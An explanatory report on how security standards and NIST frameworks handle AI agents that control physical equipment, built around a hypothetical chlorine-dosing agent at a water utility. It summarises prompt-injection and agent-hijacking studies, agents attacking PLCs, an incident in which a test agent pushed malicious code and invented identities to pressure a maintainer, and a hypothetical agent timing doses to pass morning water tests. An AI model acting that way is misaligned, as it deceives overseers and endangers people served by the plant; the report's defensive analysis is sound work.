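# Assuring the Behaviour of AI Agents in Physical Systems: How Security Standards and Risk Frameworks Would Have to Change

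## What do security standards protect, and what changes when a system acts on its own?

Operational technology (OT) is programmable equipment that senses or changes the physical world, such as industrial controllers, railway signalling, and the heating system and electronic door locks of an office block. Networks now link much of this equipment to other computers. Engineers call physical equipment controlled by networked computers a cyber-physical system, or in plainer words a connected physical system. Power grids, water plants and factories depend on such systems, and governments and standards bodies have written many rules for keeping intruders out of them.

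An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions with little or no step-by-step instruction. An agent connected to physical equipment can send a harmful command over a properly secured connection, even when there is no intruder. Behaviour assurance is justified confidence that a system's own decisions stay acceptable, whether or not anyone attacks it. Security standards provide little of this confidence because of what they protect.

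### How the equipment works

Most OT runs in control loops. In the loop that *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes, a sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller holds a set-point, the value the process should have, and uses an algorithm to work out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the correction, and the sensor measures again. Each pass takes from milliseconds to minutes, and the loop continues for as long as the process runs.

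A water plant that disinfects with chlorine has a loop of this kind. An analyser in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine concentration, a programmable logic controller (PLC, a small rugged computer) compares it with the set-point, and a dosing pump speeds up or slows down. Nothing in the loop checks whether the set-point is sensible. Operators and engineers choose it through a screen in the control room, or it comes from a higher-level loop, since designers often nest loops.

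Where a process could injure people, owners often add a safety system with its own sensor, logic and actuator. When a measurement crosses a threshold that engineers set in advance, the safety system brings the process to a safe state, in which the equipment does no unacceptable harm. Engineers call this a trip. Stouffer and colleagues note that the safety system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that it keeps working if they develop a fault.

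### What security means for a plant

Computer security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read information. Integrity means nobody has altered it without authority. Availability means information and systems are there when someone needs them. In the chlorine loop, confidentiality applies to the plant's drawings and passwords, integrity to the analyser's reading and the set-point, and availability to the running of the loop.

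For office computers, confidentiality and integrity usually matter most. In a plant, Stouffer and colleagues put integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, and physical safety above all three. Falsifying a chlorine measurement or stopping the pump can harm a town's residents, while reading the measurement does little damage. Many processes run continuously, and their owners must plan outages days or weeks ahead, so restarting a machine, the usual office remedy, may not be an option. Equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and some of it lacks the memory or processing power for modern protections.

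A security measure can itself be dangerous. A login that locks after several wrong passwords is sound practice on a laptop but a hazard on the only screen from which an operator can stop a pump. Stouffer and colleagues treat any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

People often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, which causes much confusion about AI in plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses "safety" only for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. It defines "security" in terms of properties such as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems, and neither definition mentions the quality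 of a decision.

### The main documents

Five documents, or families of documents, recur throughout this field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes four of them.

The most general is the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, describe it as voluntary guidance that helps organisations manage, reduce and communicate cybersecurity risks. It groups the results an organisation should achieve, such as an up-to-date inventory of equipment, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each organisation decides how to achieve these results.

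SP 800-53 is more concrete. It is a catalogue of controls, which are individual safeguards such as limiting users to the privileges their role needs or recording who did what. Organisations select controls according to how much harm a failure would do. A control overlay saves them some of this work because it is a set of controls already selected and adapted for one kind of system.

SP 800-82, the guide by Stouffer and colleagues, introduces OT, describes its typical weaknesses and recommends countermeasures, including layered networks that keep the most critical traffic in the most secure layer. An appendix contains an overlay that adapts nineteen families of SP 800-53 controls to OT, with separate baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. NIST began work on a fourth revision in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

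The AI Risk Management Framework instead covers the responsible use of AI systems in general. Megas and colleagues explain that, for cybersecurity risks, it refers organisations to the Cybersecurity Framework and other NIST tools. Organisations that adopt it ask whether an AI system is valid, reliable, safe and fair, as well as secure. The framework applies equally to a hiring tool and a dosing pump, and it sets no limits for physical equipment.

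IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial automation and control systems, with separate requirements for plant owners, system integrators and component makers. An owner who follows it divides the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and controls the connections, or conduits, between them. Each zone gets a target security level that rises with the strength of the threat, from 1 for casual or accidental misuse to 4 for a determined attacker with ample resources and specialist skills. Some of the text in the guide by Stouffer and colleagues comes from this series.

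US agencies now write "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires it. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, SI keeps the statutory meaning of AI for now, and agencies need not alter earlier documents. Both terms will therefore appear together for years, as they already do on the page of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project that had "AI" in its title until October 2026. Readers may confuse the new term with an older use of "SI" in SP 800-53, where it labels the system and information integrity family of controls.

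### The assumption behind the security documents

The security documents differ in detail, but all assume that someone has specified correct behaviour in advance and that security preserves it. In SP 800-82, for example, Stouffer and colleagues define the controller as the part of a system concerned with "maintaining conformance with specifications". They also describe supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, which let staff run a pipeline or a water network from one room. SCADA software already specifies which values to monitor, which ranges are acceptable and how to respond when a value falls outside its range.

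Their list of possible incidents follows the same logic, since in each case an event makes something wrong that was right before. The list includes unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, inaccurate information that reaches operators, modified software, and interference with equipment or safety systems. The security levels of IEC 62443 also measure resistance to misuse, and do not measure whether the commands that legitimate users send are good.

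The documents also cover threats other than attackers. Stouffer and colleagues include human error, natural disasters and complexity, and suggest that owners work through the faults and mistakes that could lead to harm. People can usually recognise an operator's error, though, because they can compare it with a procedure. The AI Risk Management Framework is a partial exception to the pattern, since its users examine how an AI system behaves. But they have to set their own standard of acceptable behaviour, and doing that for a particular plant is the hard part.

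The assumption is reasonable for conventional equipment. A PLC that responds correctly to a set of readings on Monday will respond the same way on Friday, as long as the hardware works and nobody has changed the program. Protecting the program therefore largely protects the behaviour.

### Where an agent departs from it

A hypothetical water utility lets an agent adjust the set-point of its chlorine loop, while the PLC still runs the pump to meet that set-point. The agent makes 200 changes a day, about one every seven minutes, and the utility has one operator on shift. The utility must keep chlorine between 0.5 and 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L), and an independent trip stops the dosing if the concentration reaches 3.0 mg/L. These limits are invented and don't come from any real regulator.

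The agent's specification is a goal, perhaps to keep the water properly disinfected at the lowest chemical cost. Nobody has written down the right set-point for four in the morning after a storm, and the utility bought the agent partly to avoid having to. The agent chooses a value at run time from the readings, forecasts and notes it has. CISA and its partners point out that developers usually build some randomness into large language models, so an agent driven by one may make different choices from identical inputs. In that case, a good result is weaker evidence of how the system will behave later than it was for the PLC.

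Suppose heavy rain has washed soil and leaves into the river. Organic matter uses up chlorine, so water that leaves the plant with a modest dose may reach the far end of the network with hardly any. After several uneventful weeks, the agent lowers the set-point to 0.6 mg/L to reduce costs. The command comes from a genuine account over an approved connection, and the value is within the permitted range. The log records the command correctly and the PLC carries it out. The trip responds only to high concentrations, so it does not act. No control in the plant has failed, but households at the edge of town receive poorly disinfected water.

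Narrowing the permitted range is of limited help, because a floor of 1.0 mg/L would also rule out 0.6 mg/L on a cold day with a clear river, when it may be the right dose. CISA and its partners suggest error-checking to keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds. This would catch a set-point of 6.0 but not one of 0.6 on the night of the storm, which is within bounds but wrong for the conditions.

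Until now, people have ensured that fit. Stouffer and colleagues observe that preset algorithms can often handle simple control, while more complex systems, such as air traffic control, need human operators to make sure that each action serves the system's larger objectives. The utility has handed part of this judgement to the agent. Its one operator could still review the changes, but one comes every seven minutes, which leaves little time for each.

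Plants have used software to pick set-points for decades, and CISA and its partners acknowledge the long use of statistical modelling and machine learning in infrastructure. In a conventional optimiser, however, an engineer writes the objective and constraints as equations over a fixed list of measurements, so a colleague can check which trade-offs the software will make. An agent that takes its goal in ordinary language and reads the shift notes has no such list. The difference is one of degree, because an agent with a narrow task and a few numerical inputs is close to an optimiser, and its owner can test it in much the same way. The example also goes beyond usual practice. According to CISA and its partners, large language models are typically found in business networks, at the top of the Purdue model (a layered description of industrial networks) and well away from the pumps.

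### Three separate questions

An owner who asks whether an agent is "safe to connect" may be asking whether the system is protected, whether the equipment is safe, or whether the agent's decision is acceptable in the circumstances. The system is protected if nobody can read, change or block what they have no right to. The equipment is safe if its controls and trips work. At the water utility, any one of the three can fail without the other two failing.

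| Event at the water utility | Is the system protected? | Is the equipment safe? | Is the agent's decision acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder with a stolen password lowers the set-point to 0.6 mg/L after the storm | No | Yes | The agent made no decision |
| The dosing pump sticks at full speed and the trip fails at 3.0 mg/L | Yes | No | Yes, its set-point was correct |
| The agent lowers the set-point to 0.6 mg/L after the storm | Yes | Yes | No |

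The intruder and the agent send the same command, so the water that reaches the taps is the same in both cases. A second authentication step at login might have stopped the intruder, but it would not have stopped the agent. A safety engineer could, and probably should, add a low-chlorine trip at 0.5 mg/L, but a level of 0.6 mg/L would not set it off.

In practice the questions also overlap. The utility's agent reads shift notes, and someone who can write in those notes might insert a line telling it to cut the dose. Security specialists call this prompt injection, where an agent reads material with instructions hidden in it and follows them as if its operator had given them. The result is a bad decision caused by a failure of protection, and an investigator who looked only at the command log could not tell it from the agent's own misjudgement.

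CISA and its partners include prompt injection in their table of AI risks in OT. The table also lists risks that need neither an attacker nor a broken part. One is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. Another is the difficulty of finding out why a model made a particular choice. So the agencies have recognised that an agent's decisions are a problem of their own, and they advise owners to test, monitor and provide failsafes. But owners still get much firmer help with protection, which has catalogues of controls and graded security levels, than with judging whether 0.6 mg/L was a reasonable choice that night. Even the overlays that NIST is preparing for agents focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

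## What goes wrong when agents control physical equipment?

A harmful set-point at the water utility can have five kinds of cause:

- An attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent, or the controller that it commands.
- An attacker leaves the computers alone and steers the agent through what it reads or senses.
- Nobody attacks the agent, but it pursues its task by a route that nobody authorised.
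- The agent meets conditions it was not prepared for.
- Several agents or controllers interact badly, although each does its own job.

The utility's existing controls would notice some of these causes far more readily than others.

Very little of the evidence comes from working plants. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a preliminary study that compared language-model agents with a classical controller on industrial tasks, says the use of such models in real-time plant operation "remains underexplored". The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (September 2026) still describes evaluations in this field as open-loop and bound to simulation. In an open-loop test, researchers grade the model's answer without letting the model act on the process and respond to the result. The survey also covers robots whose models turn images and instructions directly into movements, but it classes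 that work as demonstrations without formal guarantees. The failure rates below therefore come mostly from simulators, office software and cars, and none is an estimate for a water plant.

### An attacker takes over the computer

Security standards exist mainly to stop intruders from taking control of equipment. An intruder who reaches the PLC can write a new set-point to it directly, and one who takes over the agent's server can send commands under the agent's account. The newer worry is that intruders may use their own agents. To disturb a process, an intruder who has reached a PLC must still work out how the device communicates, which of its stored values matter, and how to stop the control program from undoing the change.

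*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this work alone. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to simplified simulations of four physical processes, gave agents built on five families of language model network access to the PLCs, and set each agent a harmful goal. In 75 of 240 runs (31.3%), the agent caused the harmful condition and sustained it for the required time. Agents succeeded at least once with every combination of PLC and process. In 98 runs the agent never obtained a valid reading from the controller, and in 62 it changed a value that the process used but could not sustain the effect. The agents began with network access, so the result applies only after a break-in, which is hard to achieve at a utility that separates its networks well.

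The usual ranking of security aims in a plant puts confidentiality last, which may understate how useful process readings are to an attacker with an agent. In runs where the agent had already changed a relevant value, it reached the harmful goal 64.0% of the time with a detailed view of the process and 44.2% of the time with a more limited one.

The utility's existing controls are most likely to work against an intruder. Network separation may block the intruder, and login monitoring may raise an alert. If the intruder writes to the PLC directly, an engineer who compares the PLC's set-point with the agent's log will find a change that the agent never sent. If the intruder controls the agent's server, the set-point and the log may agree, and the utility then has to detect the break-in from other signs, such as an unfamiliar login or an altered file. The trip still limits an overdose unless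 the intruder can reach it too.

### An attacker steers the agent

An attacker can steer an agent without a stolen password by using a kind of prompt injection that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, calls agent hijacking. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog*, first published in January 2025, current agents generally combine their developer's trusted instructions with other material in a single input, and attackers exploit the lack of separation.

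Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that hijacking an AI assistant can affect physical devices. They planted instructions in calendar invitations and emails sent to accounts that used Gemini, Google's AI assistant. When the user later asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up, Gemini read the planted instructions and acted on them. Across 14 scenarios, all on the researchers' own accounts, the effects included opening a window and switching on a boiler.

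Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using a scoring method adapted from a car-security standard. The percentage reflects their judgement of impact and likelihood, not how often attacks succeed. They reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and the company added confirmations for sensitive actions and filters that look for planted instructions. With such measures in place, the researchers put the remaining risk between very low and medium.

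CAISI's tests do provide success rates. They used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, and an agent running on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. In each test, the agent had a legitimate task and came across data containing instructions to do something else. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, to write new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had held back, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Both figures concern one model that is now two years old, so neither is strong evidence about current products. The gap between them still gives buyers reason to be cautious when a supplier quotes a low score against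 known attacks.

Attackers can also succeed more often by repeating an attack. Across five malicious tasks, CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when it repeated each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, so the model evidently resisted some tasks much more consistently than others.

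In a later and much larger public competition, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times (about 3% of attempts), including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

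The fall from 81% to single figures does not show progress, because the rates measure different things. The 81% is for the best attack that specialists had after refining it, whereas the competition's rates include every failed experiment on the way to a working attack. The competition did make attacks easier in one way, because attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, not as a real-world frequency.

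Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can try many times a day. Suppose an attacker could place a new attempt in the material behind each of the water agent's 200 daily decisions. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a day would be about 63%. CAISI's repeated trials suggest that the attempts would not be independent, so the true chance could be well below 63%, but it would still exceed 0.5%.

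The nearest test to a control room is a simulation, *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of five language-model agents ran a simplified nuclear plant while an attacker sent messages posing as, for instance, a regulator, a manager or a supplier. A session ended if the simulator showed that the plant had lost one of six critical safety functions. Across four models, this happened in 8.7% to 12.1% of 149 sessions. Lee and colleagues replayed the same recorded attacks against every model, so an attacker who adapted to a particular team might do better. They counted only failures that followed an attack, so the rates leave out mistakes the agents would have made anyway.

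At the utility, restricting who can write shift notes would give attackers fewer chances to steer the agent. Once a planted note has reached the agent, few existing controls would detect it. The operator may ask the agent for its reasons, but its explanation is poor evidence, because in many of the competition's attacks the agent's closing message did not reveal the attack. Tampering with a sensor is easier to detect. If someone makes the outlet analyser read too high, the agent will lower the dose, but a second analyser or a laboratory sample will give a different result.

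### An unattacked agent takes an unauthorised route

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge set in simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all on the live internet and directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it was apparently still trying to solve the challenge. US agencies would call a significant breach of this kind a control incident.

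Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this is not a failure rate for products on the market. The task was to break into computers, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse of the models for hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in several runs the prompt wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. Seventeen of the actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most belonged to a single sustained effort, so the runs are not independent samples. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

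The set-up does not fully explain this behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent was treating the exercise as fiction. But the runs show that an agent can go out of bounds without an attacker's help, which is enough to make this a design concern for a plant.

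Milder versions turn up in ordinary testing. In a set of 40 hacking exercises, CAISI identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 found the solution on the internet and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. The answers were correct, but the examiners had meant the models to work them out. Engineers use the term "specification gaming" for a system satisfying the wording of a goal but missing its purpose. NIST named it alongside hijacking in a request for information about agent security (Federal Register, 2026).

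The water agent could game its goal using only the plant's own controls. Suppose staff test the water at the edge of town every morning at ten, and the agent's instructions are to pass those tests at the lowest chemical cost. It could raise the dose overnight so that well-chlorinated water reaches the sampling tap at ten, then cut it for the rest of the day. Every sample would pass and every set-point would be within range. Staff would have to test at an unexpected hour to detect the lower chlorine levels.

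Existing network controls are more useful when an agent uses connections outside the plant. AISI's security team noticed the July activity through general traffic monitoring because one agent sent data through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. By then, the agent had already acted. A plant network that permits only a short list of connections could have blocked such traffic. Restricting the agent's account to one set-point would also stop it from, for example, recalibrating the analyser to improve its results.

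Driverless cars provide an example, although their software differs greatly from a language-model agent. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, contains Waymo's account of a fault in 3,067 of its cars. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo's engineers had a sensible reason for each of these features, but nobody had decided that a car should pass a stopped school bus. The company knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

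Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. By 1 December, the company had received its 20th citation of the school year, according to the Austin school district, quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a failure of supervision in January 2026, when a car stopped correctly but then drove on because a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. NHTSA announced on 9 November 2026 that it was reviewing whether the correction had worked, since most of the violations had come after it. Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has received no citations since March 2026.

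The water utility could face the same problem after a supplier updates its agent. The utility's change records would include the new version and the date, as good security practice requires, but not the change in how the agent weighs cost against chlorine.

### Conditions the agent was not prepared for

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two investigation reports commissioned by the company to reconstruct what happened next. The car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. Its software classed the event as a side collision. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously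 injured. The consultants who analysed the crash found no hardware or software failure.

Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a safe state, and after most minor collisions it probably would have. Here the car should have stayed still, but to choose that it needed to know that someone was underneath it. Koopman argues that it should at least have waited for its remote staff before moving again. He also argues that the other driver was not the only cause, because the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

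The car stopped when it did because it detected abnormal wheel slip. Without that check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check responded to a physical sign that something was wrong, without any information about a pedestrian. Much of a plant's existing protection works the same way.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, this time of 3,791 cars that might slow down for deep water on faster roads but not stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo began using maps and weather-related controls to keep its cars away from places and times with an elevated risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy. According to another report to NHTSA, Waymo had already restricted motorway driving when it announced a recall in June over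 behaviour around construction zones. In both cases the company narrowed the operating envelope, the conditions and limits within which it had grounds to expect acceptable behaviour.

For the water agent, the equivalent of a flooded road is the storm that fills the river with organic matter. Many plants measure how cloudy the incoming water is, and an alarm on that measurement would alert the operator to the change in the river. But the operator could tell from the alarm that the agent had never handled such water only if someone had recorded the range of conditions in its tests. An analyser at the edge of town would eventually show that chlorine had fallen below 0.5 mg/L, but only after the water had reached people's homes.

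*From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes that agents should handle unexpected faults themselves. Language-model agents draft a recovery plan, a simulation tests it, and another agent checks the result against limits before anything reaches the equipment. If the agents find no safe plan in time, the safety system takes over. This approach needs a simulation that represents the unfamiliar condition correctly, which is hardest when nobody foresaw the condition. It also needs a safety system with a suitable response. The utility's trip can only stop the dosing pump, which would make things worse on the night of the storm.

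### Several agents or controllers interact badly

Suppose the utility buys a second agent to schedule its pumps to use cheap electricity at night. Water now sits longer in the tanks and loses more of its chlorine. The first agent detects low readings at the edge of town and raises the dose. When prices move, the second agent changes the pumping again, the water arrives sooner, and the readings go too high, even though each agent is doing what the utility asked.

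Delay makes this worse. If water takes six hours to reach the edge of town, the chlorine agent makes about 50 changes before the first one affects the readings there. An agent that keeps correcting for low chlorine during those hours will add far too much. Delayed feedback can make a control loop swing back and forth, and engineers adjust conventional controllers to prevent this. The analysis this requires is much harder for a language model, because nobody can write its response to a given reading as an equation. *Large Language Models in the Loop* reports that researchers have largely not analysed whether systems stay stable when a language model switches them between operating modes.

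Agents can also affect each other through what they leave behind. In AISI's tests, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, even though AISI had run the agents in separate tests. Something similar might happen at a plant with a shared logbook, if one agent records a guess and the next treats it as evidence.

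The simulated nuclear plant gives mixed evidence about adding an agent to check the others. A third of the attack sessions succeeded against at least one of the four models, but none succeeded against all four, which suggests that a different model might catch what the first one misses. Yet when Lee and colleagues changed the role of a safety-adviser agent or added automatic guardrails, the same measure reduced successful attacks on one model and increased them on another. A utility would therefore have to test the particular combination of models and safeguards it planned to use.

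Existing controls would detect the swings at the water utility only when they were extreme enough to set off the trip or a low-chlorine alarm, if the utility had one. Each agent logs all its own actions, but an engineer would have to line up both logs and the readings from the edge of town by time to see that the agents were reacting to each other.

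## How is NIST changing its frameworks for agents?

NIST has five projects under way that bear on agents in physical systems. As far as its published material shows, none had produced finished requirements for such agents by early December 2026. Most of the work extends existing security documents, which deal better with intruders than with an agent's own poor decisions.

### The Cyber AI Profile

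A profile adapts the Cybersecurity Framework to one sector or technology. The preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which Megas and colleagues wrote in December 2025, covers protecting AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome in the framework, it adds considerations specific to AI and assigns a priority from 1 to 3.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and held working sessions in spring 2026 to discuss them. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April session proposed dropping the priorities, because the right order differs between sectors and would soon go out of date. The utility would lose some guidance on where to start, but an order also meant for hospitals and shops might not have suited it.

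Commenters also disliked the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the drafters used for results where they had found nothing specific to AI. Some thought it hid real differences. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for matters such as agents' privileges and the tests a system must pass before it returns to service. NIST preferred to keep the approach and reword the phrase.

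NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May session on agents sets out three options: a separate section on agents, additions throughout the profile, or additions only where agents make the most difference. NIST preferred the last, arguing that a separate section would be harder to apply alongside the rest and that additions throughout would give agents too much weight.

The essay's list of possible additions covers much more than keeping intruders out. Owners would set permitted levels of autonomy, decide when a person must approve an action, log what an agent read and did, and plan for unintended autonomous actions. They would also have rate limits, a way to undo changes and a kill switch. NIST adds "fail-closed behavior where appropriate". In computer security, a system that fails closed blocks activity when something goes wrong. The qualifier "where appropriate" matters a great deal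 at the water utility, because a dosing pump that failed closed on the night of the storm would send out untreated water.

NIST planned to release a fuller draft, the initial public draft, during 2026. In mid-November the page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later draft.

### The agent initiative and the AI Risk Management Framework

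CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 as a programme of work, so it contains no controls that an owner could apply. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, CAISI will support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. The announcement's examples of agents are programs that write code, manage email and calendars, and shop. CAISI also planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists the sectors covered as finance, health care and education, which leaves out water, power and manufacturing.

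The initiative also incorporated a request for information on agent security that NIST had issued in January. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that NIST sought comments on threats, technical controls, assessment methods and deployment safeguards. NIST received more than 500 responses, and its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) confirms that they will inform the agent overlay. Work on how systems identify agents has continued separately, for example in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

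The AI Risk Management Framework already covers validity, reliability and safety, so it could be a natural place for guidance on an agent's decisions. However, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a revision to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which have no bearing on decisions such as an agent's choice of chlorine set-point. NIST had not mentioned a revised edition on its AI programme page by 30 September 2026.

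### The concept note for critical infrastructure

The project closest to the utility's problem is one of the least developed. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a profile of the AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure, including OT. The note lists deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's "stringent requirements".

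Deterministic behaviour means the same response to the same inputs, so a strict reading would rule out a water agent whose language model has built-in randomness. A looser reading would allow the agent if the utility put a simple program with fixed rules between it and the PLC, so that its choices could vary only within set limits. One of the note's examples supports the looser reading, because it describes robots and vehicles that have "deterministic fail-safe controllers" alongside their other systems.

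Graceful degradation means a system loses functions in stages as conditions worsen. If the sensor that measures the river's cloudiness failed, the agent might stop changing the set-point but continue to advise the operator. Fail-safe operation means a failure leaves the equipment in a safe state, which for this utility usually means continuing to dose.

Sheh and Stanley also describe plant-monitoring systems whose owners watch for conditions outside "verified regions of validity". These regions are an operating envelope, and watching for conditions outside them directly addresses the storm. However, the note's only example that uses the word "agents" is software that responds to cyberattacks.

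NIST's *Concept Note* is two pages long and sets no thresholds. In it, NIST asks readers for use cases, common points of confusion and existing policies that need reinterpretation. In June 2026, its web page offered the note and a mailing list, but no draft profile.

### How a control overlay works

The overlays are the most concrete of the five projects because they would specify which SP 800-53 controls an owner should apply and how. NIST (2025) proposed them in a concept paper that covered generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. According to ExecutiveGov, the paper's example of an agent is an office assistant that performs tasks such as creating calendar entries.

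In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline that applies the method to predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. In one of its two use cases, which is close to plant work, a model reads sensor data, predicts equipment failures and raises maintenance orders. NIST starts with its published list of attacks on AI systems and finds the SP 800-53 controls that counter each attack. It then assumes the organisation already has the standard set of controls for a moderate-impact system, and adapts the selected controls to the use case.

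Each entry in an overlay names the control, the stages of the model's life it applies to, any assumptions, and the attacks it addresses. The drafters can tailor a control by changing the requirement, filling in a value that SP 800-53 leaves to the organisation, or adding to the discussion, which is explanatory text. For example, the outline fills in the timing of vulnerability scans, which organisations run when they first deploy the system, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals they choose according to risk.

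All eleven sample controls in the outline's summary table have new discussion text, and one also has a new value, but none has a changed requirement. If the agent overlay follows this pattern, it will explain existing requirements more than it adds new ones. NIST has invited suggestions for new controls, so this pattern may change.

The assumption of moderate impact is also a problem for the utility, because a system that could make a town ill may well be high-impact. NIST intends to revisit the assumption. The utility would also need to combine the agent overlay with the OT overlay in SP 800-82.

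NIST planned to publish the first two volumes, the general method and the predictive overlay, as drafts by the end of June 2026. The last volume, D (IR 8605D), covers agents, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 2 December 2026 the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed the concept paper and the January outline but no draft of any volume. The utility therefore cannot count on an agent overlay soon.

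### Six controls adapted to the water agent

The utility could write its own version in the meantime. The six controls below come from SP 800-53, where "SI" in a control number means System and Information Integrity. In the January outline, NIST tailors only one of them, least privilege. It lists four others without tailoring them and omits AU-12, although it includes two related logging controls. The added requirements are illustrations for the invented utility, and NIST has not proposed them.

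Under least privilege (AC-6), an organisation gives each user, and each program that acts for a user, only the access needed for the task. In the outline, NIST applies this to AI agents and suggests that organisations consider giving each system its own identity. The water agent would have its own account, with permission to change only the chlorine set-point. AC-6 does not specify how far or how fast the agent may move that set-point. For example, the organisation could let the agent change it by at most 0.1 mg/L at a time and 0.3 mg/L in an hour, and forbid it to go below 1.0 mg/L while the incoming water is cloudier than a stated level. Without the hourly cap, the agent's changes, about eight an hour, could add up to 0.8 mg/L, more than half of the permitted range.

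Input validation (SI-10) requires checks that incoming information has the right form and acceptable values. These checks would reject an analyser reading of minus 4 but accept a planted shift note, because it is ordinary text, or a false reading that looked plausible. For example, an owner could let the agent receive notes only from named staff and have it stop making changes if two chlorine analysers differ by more than 0.2 mg/L. In the May essay, NIST also suggests treating all external content as untrusted and keeping it separate from instructions. Owners should try to do this but cannot rely on the separation, because CAISI found that current agents generally combine external content and instructions in a single input.

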